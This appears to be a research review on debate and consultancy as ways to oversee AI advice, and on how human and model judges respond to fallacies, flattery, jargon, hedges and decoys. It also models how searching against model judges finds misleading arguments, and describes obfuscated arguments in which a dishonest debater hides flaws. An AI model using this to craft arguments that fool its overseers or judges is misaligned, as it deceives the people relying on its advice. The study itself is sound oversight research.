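A lone advocate for a falsehood won 63% of the time, but only 30% of the time when an opponent could reply. Advocates for the truth also did worse against an opponent, winning 70% of the time compared with 84% when alone.

Debate thus helps protect against a dishonest adviser but makes verdicts less accurate when the adviser is honest. If these rates stayed the same, consultancy would give more accurate verdicts than debate when the consultant argued for a falsehood less than about 30% of the time, and debate would be more accurate above that. But people might trust a usually honest consultant more, which would make its rare falsehoods more dangerous.

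Debate mainly helped participants with mainstream beliefs, who were 15 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For skeptical participants, the difference was under 5 points and not statistically significant. The mainstream group was easier to mislead, with 29% of its answers correct after a consultant argued for a falsehood, compared with 47% for the skeptical group.

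Rahman and colleagues then replaced the human judges with models. After debate, ordinary GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%, almost the same as people. When GPT-4o adopted the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants, its accuracy rose to 78.5% if the debaters knew about those beliefs and 77.3% if they didn't. So tailoring the arguments to the judge explains little of the improvement, and the reason for the rest is unclear. Every kind of judge was more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and the difference was largest for Qwen, at 19 points.

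People and models can be similarly accurate but make different mistakes. After debate, ordinary GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the human participants on 67.9% of claims. If they had made their mistakes independently, they would have agreed on about 58%. So some of their errors overlapped, possibly just because certain claims were hard for anyone to judge. After consultancy, ordinary GPT-4o agreed with people on only 52.2% of claims. Giving it human-like beliefs raised this to 64.7%, but made no real difference to agreement after debate.

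None of these results shows that a reply cancels a particular fallacy or rhetorical device. Rahman and colleagues found that the debaters mostly cited conflicting evidence and rarely used stories, rapport or appeals to empathy. Their experiment tested convincing-looking evidence for false claims. To test a device, researchers would have to add it to one side of a debate and compare its effect with and without a reply. The debaters were also following instructions to persuade and had not trained against the judge. Such training could produce more effective falsehoods.

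Debate has also done less well when compared with simply believing the model. For *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 192 people difficult questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. People who could consult GPT-3.5 were right 69% of the time. Those who also saw its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, but GPT-3.5 alone scored 75%. The debates had only one turn, so neither argument replied to the other.

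In a second experiment, participants read GPT-4's answers and then researched them online, some with a list of questions to investigate. They had much more time than the people in the political conversations and could check the model's claims against other sources. Participants with and without the list still became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, including the wrong ones.

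## People and models judging the same material

Most of the experiments so far tested either people or models, so any difference between their results could come from the material or the task. Rahman and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people and models the same COVID-19 debates. A few other researchers have given both the same arguments or answers, but only Nahar and colleagues used a range of named fallacies.

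### Fallacies in news comments

Nahar and colleagues chose 48 news articles on fairly calm subjects, such as digital rights and the environment. For each article, they took one fallacious comment and one sound comment from an existing dataset. In one appeal to tradition, the commenter argues that people should keep fearing snakes because this fear has long saved lives in Nepal.

In January 2026, 505 Americans each read 32 of the comments, half of them fallacious, and rated how logical they were from 1 to 5. Some participants read that a human had written the comments. Others read that the author was an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, and the rest learned nothing about the author. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same five conditions. These are the average ratings, adjusted for differences between participants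 and between comments:

| Judge | Supposed author | Fallacious comments | Sound comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No label | 2.40 | 3.87 | 1.47 |
| People | AI | 2.53 | 3.81 | 1.28 |
| People | AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.88 | 1.29 |
| People | Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.86 | 0.49 |
| People | Human | 3.35 | 3.77 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No label | 2.33 | 3.67 | 1.34 |
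| GPT-5.2 | No label | 2.72 | 3.52 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No label | 2.20 | 2.94 | 0.74 |

People who saw no label seem to have separated sound comments from fallacious ones about as well as the models did. They did at least as well as any of the models when the models' averages are adjusted. The unadjusted averages give the models wider gaps between sound and fallacious comments, of 1.29 for Claude, 1.35 for GPT-5.2 and 1.90 for Gemini, and on those figures Gemini did better than people.

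With the human label, people's gap shrank to 0.42, which is smaller than any model's gap under any label. The label hardly changed the models' ratings of fallacious comments, raising them by at most 0.11 compared with no label. Averaged over all five conditions, those ratings ranged from 2.19 to 2.68.

All three models still rated both kinds of comment slightly lower, by 0.04 to 0.33 points, when they were labelled as written by an AI rather than a human. Labels had much larger effects in earlier experiments. Marioriyad and colleagues found that judges favored answers labelled as human, and the judges in the study by Tapwal and colleagues revised most of their verdicts when the researchers corrected false labels. Those judges compared two texts with different labels, whereas Nahar's models rated one comment at a time. A model whose scores barely change with the label may still rely on it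 when choosing between two texts.

People and models also differed in which fallacies they rated most logical. People gave relatively high ratings to hasty generalizations and false dilemmas, while the models gave their highest ratings to appeals to nature and tradition. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people and models have complementary weaknesses and could check each other's work.

The ranking is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but it doesn't establish that people fall for one set of fallacies and models for another. Both groups rated appeals to nature and tradition above appeals to the majority and slippery slopes. They went in opposite directions in only one of the comparisons the paper lists, where people rated hasty generalizations above appeals to tradition and models did the reverse. The paper reports which differences were significant, but not how large they were. Hundreds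 of people rated the 48 fallacious comments, but each of the eight fallacies had only about six examples, so one unusually plausible generalization could raise the human average for that fallacy.

Confidence was a poor guide to whether a comment was sound. People's confidence averaged 3.86 out of 5 for fallacious comments and 3.90 for sound ones, and the models' confidence was higher for both. People were less confident about hasty generalizations, so their doubt may have been a warning sign in those cases. The models' confidence was highest for appeals to nature and tradition, the fallacies they also rated most logical.

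The researchers also asked the models to look for fallacies step by step. This made the models stricter with all comments but no better at telling them apart. Without a label, Gemini's unadjusted gap fell from 1.90 to 1.64, and the other two models' gaps also shrank.

Several features of the experiment probably made people look less gullible than they are in ordinary life. They received a short introduction to fallacies before they began, while the models' standard instructions didn't mention fallacies. Half of the comments were fallacious, which is presumably more than people see in a normal comment section. The participants also rated the comments' logic rather than saying whether they believed the conclusions, and people can be swayed by a comment even if they find it illogical.

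### Replies that changed someone's mind

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compares models with people who had publicly said that an argument changed their view. The material comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds.

The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. The researchers included only direct replies, so that a delta reflected a single argument and not a long exchange. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3, then played the poster. Each model read the post and one reply, and said whether the reply had changed its view.

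Agreement with the real posters was poor. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Kappa has a simple meaning here, because exactly half of the replies had succeeded. Let $s$ be the share of successful replies that a model accepts and $u$ the share of unsuccessful ones. The expected agreement is 0.5 whatever the model does, so

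$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 2 \times \frac{s + (1 - u)}{2} - 1 = s - u$$

GPT-5.5 accepted replies that had worked on a person only about 18 percentage points more often than replies that had not. The models differed much more in how many replies they accepted overall than in the size of this gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the successful replies and 75% of the unsuccessful ones, while GLM-4.7 accepted 38% and 27%.

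This doesn't prove that models react differently from people in general. Each delta records one person's reaction, and no other person judged the same replies. Another reader might also have disagreed with the poster, since even the two law graduates in the legal experiment barely agreed about which arguments would persuade. Some labels are also arguably wrong, because a reply counts as unsuccessful even if its author persuaded the poster later in the discussion. The models agreed more with one another, with kappas from 0.19 to 0.55. That suggests they share some tendencies, but they also all worked from the same text, while each poster also had reasons from their own life for holding the view.

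Chen, Chen and Li then looked for features that made a reply more likely to succeed. They report odds ratios, where a value above 1 means that replies with more of the feature succeeded more often:

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other sites | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Words that differ from those in the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
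| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 (not significant) | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

The clearest difference is that people responded better to replies that brought in new vocabulary, which the researchers take as a sign of new ideas, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the post. The table doesn't support the researchers' claim that models respond more to formatting, because the two odds ratios are almost the same. The result for models was significant and the one for people narrowly missed significance, which is unsurprising when the analysis pools the judgments of eight models.

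Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models, so these might be shared weaknesses. But longer replies may contain better arguments, and links may lead to real evidence. To find out, a researcher would have to pad a reply or add useless links and see whether people and models still favored it.

GPT-5.1 also used Aristotle's scheme to label each reply's appeals to reason, emotion and credibility (such as personal experience or an expert source). The researchers conclude that models give less weight to emotion and more to credibility than people do.

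| Appeals in the reply | Share of replies | Persuaded people | Persuaded models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion only | 1.0% | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Credibility only | 0.2% | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| Credibility and emotion | Under 2% | 42.9% | 49.1% |
| Reason, emotion and credibility | 15.2% | 57.1% | 65.9% |

The evidence about emotion is suggestive but rests on only about 60 replies. The evidence about credibility is weaker. Only about 13 replies relied on credibility alone, and people and models accepted them at nearly the same rate. The last row covers about 900 replies, so the difference there is unlikely to be due to chance. But those replies also contained reasons and emotional appeals, and they were probably longer. Any of these qualities may have led models to favor them.

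The type of opinion made no clear difference. Models agreed with posters about equally poorly on claims of fact, value judgments and policy proposals.

The wording of the question mattered a great deal, however. When the researchers asked the models to predict, as an outside observer, whether a reply would change the poster's mind, all eight became harder to persuade. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance rate fell from 84% to 24% for successful replies and from 75% to 17% for unsuccessful ones. Whether models seem more persuadable than people therefore depends on the role they are given.

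### Speeches and debates

People and models rating long speeches agree more about which speeches are good than about what scores to give them. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 opening speeches for debates, each about 600 words long. Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how well it supported its side. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and older computer systems produced the rest. These systems included GPT-2, an early language model whose speeches may flow well but have weak arguments.

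Twenty-three models rated the same speeches as people. The best models agreed with individual human raters about as well as those raters agreed with each other. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did consistently worse. The average scores that five strong models gave each source of speeches had correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 with people's average scores.

Strong models gave lower scores than people, though, especially to the machine-made speeches. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the human speeches about 4 on average, as people did, but it gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave them. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that averaging fifteen human raters smooths out extreme scores. That could explain why the human scores vary less, but not why their average is higher. People may instead have scored more generously, or given credit for fluent language even when the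 argument was poor. If they did reward fluency, smooth but empty speeches would fool people but not strong models.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. Their five best AI judges, including some made by other companies, all rated these above the speeches by human experts. No people rated the new speeches, so this experiment can't show whether they were better or just the kind of speech that models rate highly. The human speeches were also transcripts of spoken recordings, whereas GPT-4.1 wrote tidy paragraphs with an introduction, three arguments and a summary. That structure may have raised the models' ratings, but it might have raised people's ratings too.

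In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, De Wynter and Yuan (2025) had five professional annotators and four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, assess 51 complete informal debates. A person argued with a chatbot in 38 of them, and two models argued with each other in the other 13. The annotators didn't know that any of the debaters were AIs.

The annotators agreed closely on the quality of individual arguments (average kappa 0.86) but much less on who had won (0.41). The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from none to 0.6. It was highest when GPT-4o judged whether the reasons in an argument were consistent and relevant. Models often reported that an argument gave no reasons when the annotators had found some.

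The annotators and the models also chose winners differently. The annotators called 24% of the debates a draw, while GPT-4o did so in 2%, o3-mini in 4%, and the other two models in none. The models chose the debater listed second, which was an AI, in 62% of debates. The annotators chose that debater in about 49% of the debates they didn't call a draw. The models may have rated the AI's arguments higher, or they may have favored the second position, as some of the judges in the legal experiment did.

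People's verdicts can also differ from their ratings. In the debates between a person and a chatbot, the annotators marked 51% of the chatbot's arguments as particularly good, compared with 31% of the person's, but didn't award the chatbots' side most of the wins. De Wynter and Yuan found that the annotators chose the debater to whom they had given more points in 73% of debates, while the models did so in 55% on average. The researchers infer that the models don't understand the debates, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because the annotators presumably understood the debates and still contradicted their own points in about a quarter of them.

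### Decoys and honest doubt

None of those debates or speeches had a correct verdict. *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (Liu and He, 2024) came closer to measuring mistakes. People and models rated the credibility of web pages about COVID-19 treatments, and some of the pages contained misinformation. The experiments tested the decoy effect, in which a worse option makes a similar one look better. For example, a blatantly false page might make a less obvious falsehood look credible.

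People and models both showed the effect, which makes the decoy a good candidate for a shared weakness, though models showed it across more topics and conditions. Larger and newer models were generally better at telling credible pages from misinformation, but they were also more likely to rate misinformation higher when a more blatant falsehood appeared with it. More accurate judges are therefore not necessarily harder to manipulate.

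Models and people seem to differ more in how they treat expressions of uncertainty. In the main experiment of *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), five models judged whether 2,000 answers to factual questions were right, given the correct answer to each question. GPT-4o had written extra versions of each answer, one with a confident phrase such as "I am confident that" and one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but".

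Hedging made most of the judges stricter. When GPT-4o judged a set of answers by GPT-4, it accepted 93% of the correct ones in their plain form but only 74% when they contained a hedge. It also accepted fewer of the wrong ones, 11% instead of 18%. The gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers fell from 75 to 62 points, so it also became worse at telling them apart. When the published results for all 2,000 answers are combined, hedging cut GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10 points and Llama 3 8B's by about 26, but made almost no difference to GPT-4 Turbo's.

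Nine people did the same task with 100 of the answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for confident ones and 87.0% for hedged ones. With so few answers, the experiment could have missed a change of a few percentage points, but probably not a change of ten points.

The task was easy for people because they were given the correct answer and only had to check for a match. The result doesn't show that they would ignore a hedge if they couldn't check. They would then have good reason to consider it, because an author's doubt is some evidence that their answer is wrong. The models were also given the correct answer, so their behavior is harder to defend.

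In another test, the models had to choose between a correct answer and a wrong one, this time without a reference answer. Adding a confident phrase to the wrong answer didn't make them choose it more often. GPT-4o chose the correct answer 93% of the time when both were plain and 95% when the wrong one sounded confident. The models did worse when the wrong answer sounded confident and the correct one also expressed doubt. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 77% with two plain answers to 52%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 93% to 90%. No people took this version of the test.

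A judge that penalizes hedges could change which of two models looks better. Llama 3 70B chose GPT-4o's output over GPT-3.5's in 59% of comparisons, but in only 23% after researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's output. If developers used such a judge in training, they would reward models for not expressing uncertainty.

### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features of style on people, four reward models and three model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). For example, an answer about exercise might begin with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" or replace "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis".

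To make each pair, a model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Both answers in the pair were rewrites, so the judge couldn't simply be reacting to signs of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers took the majority view.

Both people and models preferred lists. The models chose the version with a list about 90% of the time, and the reward models' preference for lists closely matched people's. Of the five features, structure is therefore the most likely to be a shared weakness, although a list is sometimes easier to read, so preferring it may be justified.

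Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs testing jargon or vagueness. They tended to choose the jargon-filled or vague answer more often than people did, and model judges also preferred vague answers more than people did. An author could therefore raise a model's score with technical or vague language that human readers don't like.

Reward models and model judges respond differently to flattery. The model judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it in about half of the pairs. The reward models chose it at about the same rate as people, or a slightly lower one, but often in different pairs. They disagreed with people on 41% of pairs, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their choices were unrelated to people's.

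Length had a smaller effect, with models choosing the longer version about 60% of the time, but their choices differed from people's more on length and vagueness than on the other features. Longer replies succeeded with both people and models on ChangeMyView, perhaps because their writers used the space to make more arguments, whereas the rewriting here was supposed to add words without adding substance.

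The scoring may exaggerate the difference between people and models. Participants could call a pair a tie, and the paper's formula counts a tie as not preferring the altered answer. The reward models gave numerical scores, so their ratings almost never tied. If many participants compared a flattering answer with a plain one and called the two a tie, more than half of the rest may have chosen the flattering one.

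Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 of the human choices used to train the reward models. People chose the answer with structure 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The reward models' strong preference for jargon was therefore much larger than the slight preference in their training data.

The researchers reduced some of these differences by further training the reward models on examples in which the losing answer contained one of the features. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose by about 5 points for structure and 4 for flattery, because the reward models had not overvalued those features before.

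These pairs tested which answer a judge preferred, not whether the judge accepted a false claim. A judge who dislikes jargon might still believe a false statement that contains it. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and judges' reactions to some devices may have changed since, as they seem to have for invented citations.

### Results by form

The table below compares people and models for each form of argument or presentation. "Yes" in the last column means both results come from the same material. In the other rows, any difference between people and models could be due to differences in the material. A dash means none of the experiments described so far tested the form on that kind of judge.

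| Form | People | Models | Same material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty generalization | Rated relatively logical | Rated less logical than appeals to nature and tradition | Yes: Nahar and colleagues |
| False dilemma | Rated relatively logical | Rated less logical than appeals to nature and tradition | Yes: Nahar and colleagues |
| Appeals to nature and tradition | Rated more logical than appeals to the majority | Rated the most logical | Yes: Nahar and colleagues |
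| Slippery slope | Rated relatively illogical | Rated relatively illogical | Yes: Nahar and colleagues |
| Appeal to majority, as an argument | Rated relatively illogical | Rated less logical than appeals to nature and tradition | Yes: Nahar and colleagues |
| Claimed majority beside an answer | — | Changes some verdicts, in either direction | No |
| "Written by a human" | Fallacies seem much more logical | Little effect on ratings of single comments | Yes: Nahar and colleagues |
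| Purely emotional appeal | Persuaded 42% | Persuaded 24% | Yes, but only about 60 replies: Chen, Chen and Li |
| Emotional wording added to an argument or answer | Fallacies harder to name, but hardly more convincing | Usually counts against the answer | No |
| New vocabulary in a reply | More persuasive | Less persuasive | Yes: Chen, Chen and Li |
| Blatant falsehood as a decoy | Can make other misinformation seem more credible | Same effect, in more conditions | Yes: Liu and He |
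| Admission of doubt | No clear effect with the correct answer in view | Correct answers often rejected | Yes: *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* |
| Confident phrase | No clear effect with the correct answer in view | Little effect or a slight penalty in most models | Yes: *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* |
| List format | Strongly preferred | Strongly preferred | Yes: Bharadwaj and colleagues |
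| Jargon and vagueness | Preferred less often than by models | Preferred more often, especially by reward models | Yes: Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| Flattery | Preferred in about half of pairs | Preferred by model judges in 75% to 85% of pairs, and by reward models about as often as by people | Yes: Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| Invented citation | — | Counts against the answer with most 2026 judges | No |
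| Repetition | Makes statements seem truer | — | No |

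## Why a weakness found in a model might or might not exist in people

Suppose a system writes many arguments for a false claim, and a developer keeps the one that a model judge scores highest. That argument may score well because of something that also sways people, such as a list format, or something that sways mainly models, such as jargon. If it fools people more often than an ordinary argument for the same claim does, people share the model's weakness.

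### A simple model of selection

We can write a model judge's score for an argument as $S + M$ and a person's score as $S + H$. The shared weakness, $S$, is whatever raises both scores without making the claim truer, while $M$ is specific to the model and $H$ is specific to people. We assume the three terms are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero.

With best-of-n selection, the winner among $n$ arguments is the one with the highest $S + M$. On average, its shared part is

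$$E[S_{\text{winner}}] = \frac{\text{var}(S)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(S) + \text{var}(M)}} \times e_n$$

where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The formula combines two facts. The winner's total score is on average $e_n$ standard deviations above the mean, and one standard deviation of the total is $\sqrt{\text{var}(S) + \text{var}(M)}$. Of that total, $S$ contributes on average a fraction $\text{var}(S)/(\text{var}(S) + \text{var}(M))$. The winner's $M$ follows the same formula, with $\text{var}(M)$ on top.

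For example, suppose $S$ has a standard deviation of 0.5 and $M$ a standard deviation of 1 (both invented values), and the system writes 100 arguments, so $e_n$ is about 2.51. The winner's score is then 2.80 above average, with 0.56 coming from $S$ and 2.24 from $M$. Most of what impressed the judge therefore has no effect on people. If $H$ also has a standard deviation of 1, a person would rate the winner above a randomly chosen argument about 64% of the time.

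Now suppose the developer averages the scores of ten judges whose $M$ terms are independent. Averaging doesn't change $S$, which all ten judges share, but it cuts the variance of $M$ to a tenth. The winner's $S$ is now 1.06, and a person would prefer it to a random argument about three times in four. The panel's score rises by only 1.48, compared with 2.80 for the single judge. So the panel is harder to fool, but the arguments that do best against it are more misleading to people. Repairing a judge has the same effect. If the developer removed $M$ completely, the winner's $S$ would be 1.25. Fixing or averaging away a model's own weaknesses can therefore mean that the arguments the search finds exploit the weaknesses people share.

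A bad judge is still worth replacing. The calculation covers only arguments for false claims, and a better judge should also choose true claims more often when some are available.

If the two scores are jointly normal, the winner's average score from people also equals $r \times \sigma \times e_n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of people's scores and $r$ is the correlation between the model's scores and people's. In the single-judge example, $r$ is 0.2. Researchers could estimate $r$ by having people and a model rate the same unselected arguments for false claims. The correlation could be negative if the model gives higher scores for something that annoys people, in which case selection would favor arguments that people find less persuasive.

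### Where the model breaks down

Real judges' errors are not independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges from five small open models, each with two kinds of prompt, and had them choose between 1,133 pairs of answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

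$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

The winner's $S$ in the example would be 0.86 rather than 1.06 if there were 3.5 independent judges instead of ten. But this assumes that people make none of the correlated errors. They may make some of them, and those errors would belong in $S$.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) comes closer to isolating errors that only models share. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so every error meant disagreeing with the human majority. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which would almost never happen if they were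 independent. In about half of these shared errors, the models labeled the pair a contradiction when most people didn't.

If the $M$ terms in the example had that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The winner's $S$ would be 0.78, and the part that fools models as a group would be 1.22. Correlated errors make a panel easier to fool, but they also mean that more of what the search finds will not fool people.

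Hossain and colleagues found an even higher correlation between the errors of three stronger judges, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this correlation, since accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong label. The correlation between a strong judge's errors and a small open model's was only 0.07.

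The normal distribution is another questionable assumption, because it makes extreme values very rare. If $M$ has heavier tails, a few arguments will have an enormous $M$, and selection will find those whatever their $S$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports a simulation of a similar problem, in which each candidate's score was its true quality plus an error, and the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 candidates won. The winner's quality kept rising with the number of candidates when the errors were normal, but never rose much above average when they came from the Lévy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails. Quality corresponds to $S$ here and error to $M$, so a rare but huge loophole in the judge would draw the search toward that loophole and away from anything that affects people. If $S$ had the heavy tails instead, transfer would be stronger than the formula predicts.

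The model also assumes that the search chooses among ordinary pieces of writing. A search that changes a text one character at a time could produce a string that the judge scores highly but that looks like gibberish to people. Then $M$ would be high where people's scores are low, so the terms would not be independent. Best-of-n selection mostly avoids this problem, because a language model wrote every candidate in the usual way.

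### Altered images that fool networks and people

The closest tested analogue comes from vision. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err, such as a photograph of a cat altered slightly so that an image-recognition network labels it a dog. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues computed image changes that fooled ten networks at once. They added a layer to each network that blurred the image roughly as the eye does.

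The researchers then showed the images to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern. Participants had to choose between two options, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on the altered images than on the originals or on images with the same alteration flipped upside down, although the difference from the flipped version was borderline for spiders and snakes. The flipped version adds just as much visual noise but almost never fooled the networks.

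In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might have to label an airplane as a cat or a dog after researchers had altered the picture so that the networks would classify it as a dog. Participants chose the targeted animal more than half the time. The alterations therefore pushed people toward a particular answer rather than just making the picture harder to see. People with unlimited time generally still recognized the original object.

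Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that error rates under brief viewing were 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the flipped control. This figure probably comes from the 2018 study's data rather than a replication, since the number of participants in each part matches exactly.

Their later experiments were new and had no time limit. In each one, about 390 people saw two altered versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like a given thing, such as a cat. The picture could be of an omelet, so there was often no sensible answer. People chose the version that the networks scored as more catlike about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In one experiment, even changes of at most 2 brightness levels out of 255 had an effect, and people chose the version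 altered to look more like the target on 52% of trials. A network that the researchers had not used to make the alterations chose that version on 85.3%.

In the score model, $S$ exists but is small compared with $M$. The shift was 2 points above chance for people and 35 for the unseen network. The shift in people appeared in a comparison designed to reveal slight preferences, and people rarely misidentified a single altered image when they had time to look.

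Altering a picture to fool ten networks at once resembles averaging ten judges, so it should bring out weaknesses they share. Elsayed and colleagues altered a cat picture using between one and ten networks, and thought it looked more like a dog when they used more networks. This fits the prediction, but they judged by eye and used only one picture, which already looked somewhat like a dog.

Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. Alterations produced with two quite different network designs influenced people, so the effect probably doesn't depend on a network's resemblance to the brain. Other researchers disagree about how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict how a network will label images designed to fool it. But *What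 do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and answer options. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as color. Both papers cover stranger images than the lightly altered photographs, so the dispute doesn't settle whether the smaller effect of those photographs on people is real.

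### Long arguments with one hidden flaw

People and models could also share a weakness because both have limited time to check an argument. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes experiments with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number so large that finding its factors is infeasible, although a quick test shows that it has some. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are no prime factors below some number $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without factoring the number. If the judge picks one claim to examine, the dishonest debater can split its range in two and make the same argument again.

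Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a careful judge, because the honest debater could explain why factors are so hard to find. They had more trouble with physics questions, such as one about icebergs. The dishonest debater would choose a subclaim that was probably true if the false answer were right and had about an even chance of being true otherwise, argue for it, and then repeat the process many times. Some of the subclaims would be false, but the debater didn't need to know which ones, so cross-examination couldn't reveal them.

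Some honest arguments are also long and depend on every step, so a judge who distrusted all arguments of this form would reject some true conclusions. In Barnes and Christiano's honest examples, about 30 parts made up less than half of an argument, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a part to side with the honest debater. If 30 independent steps each have a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 74%. The judge therefore has to tell the honest arguments from the misleading ones, since accepting all of them would let in false conclusions.

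This reasoning applies to any judge that can't check every step, but it doesn't guarantee that a weakness found in a model also exists in people. A model may check all forty steps of an argument where a person would check ten. Arguments that still fool the model would then probably fool the person too, though the search would find fewer of them. If the model is the less careful judge, an expert might immediately see a flaw that the model missed. Barnes and Christiano give worked examples but no error rates, and they did not compare people with models.

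### A reply that scores uncertainty

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which a debater doesn't benefit from hiding a flaw. A prover states an answer and divides the argument for it into subclaims. An estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and earns a reward for being right. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one small claim, which a human judge checks.

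Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point, and the prover gains almost nothing. The estimator can therefore limit the prover's gain without finding the flaw, as long as it is suitably unsure about where the flaw is.

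The researchers prove that an honest estimator can on average compete with a dishonest prover without vastly more computing power. They have corrected an error in an earlier version of the main theorem. The bound on the estimator's effort includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the theory requires $q$ to stay small.

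An honest prover can win only if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, for a reasonably small number $\rho$. In the paper's example, the conclusion is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. Here $\rho$ is 4. For a proof with ten steps that must all be right, $\rho$ is 10. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal can grow as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of rounds, so five rounds could take about 1,000 debates for the drug studies and 100,000 for the proof.

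If the prover has only unstable arguments, it will lose even when its answer is true. The rules protect the judge partly by rejecting the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano could not distinguish from dishonest ones. The guarantees hold on average, not for every question. They also depend on the human judge being right about the final small claim. If that claim exploits a shared weakness, the protocol offers no protection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors as a problem for future work.

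There is little evidence so far on whether models can learn to follow these rules. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to debate passages of text. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% in the smallest version, and the prover's behavior hardly changed. Guan and Hou attribute these results to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and how models learn, but models this small often produced subclaims that had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou did not test hidden flaws, and say their results don't refute the theory.

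### Why human judges need their own tests

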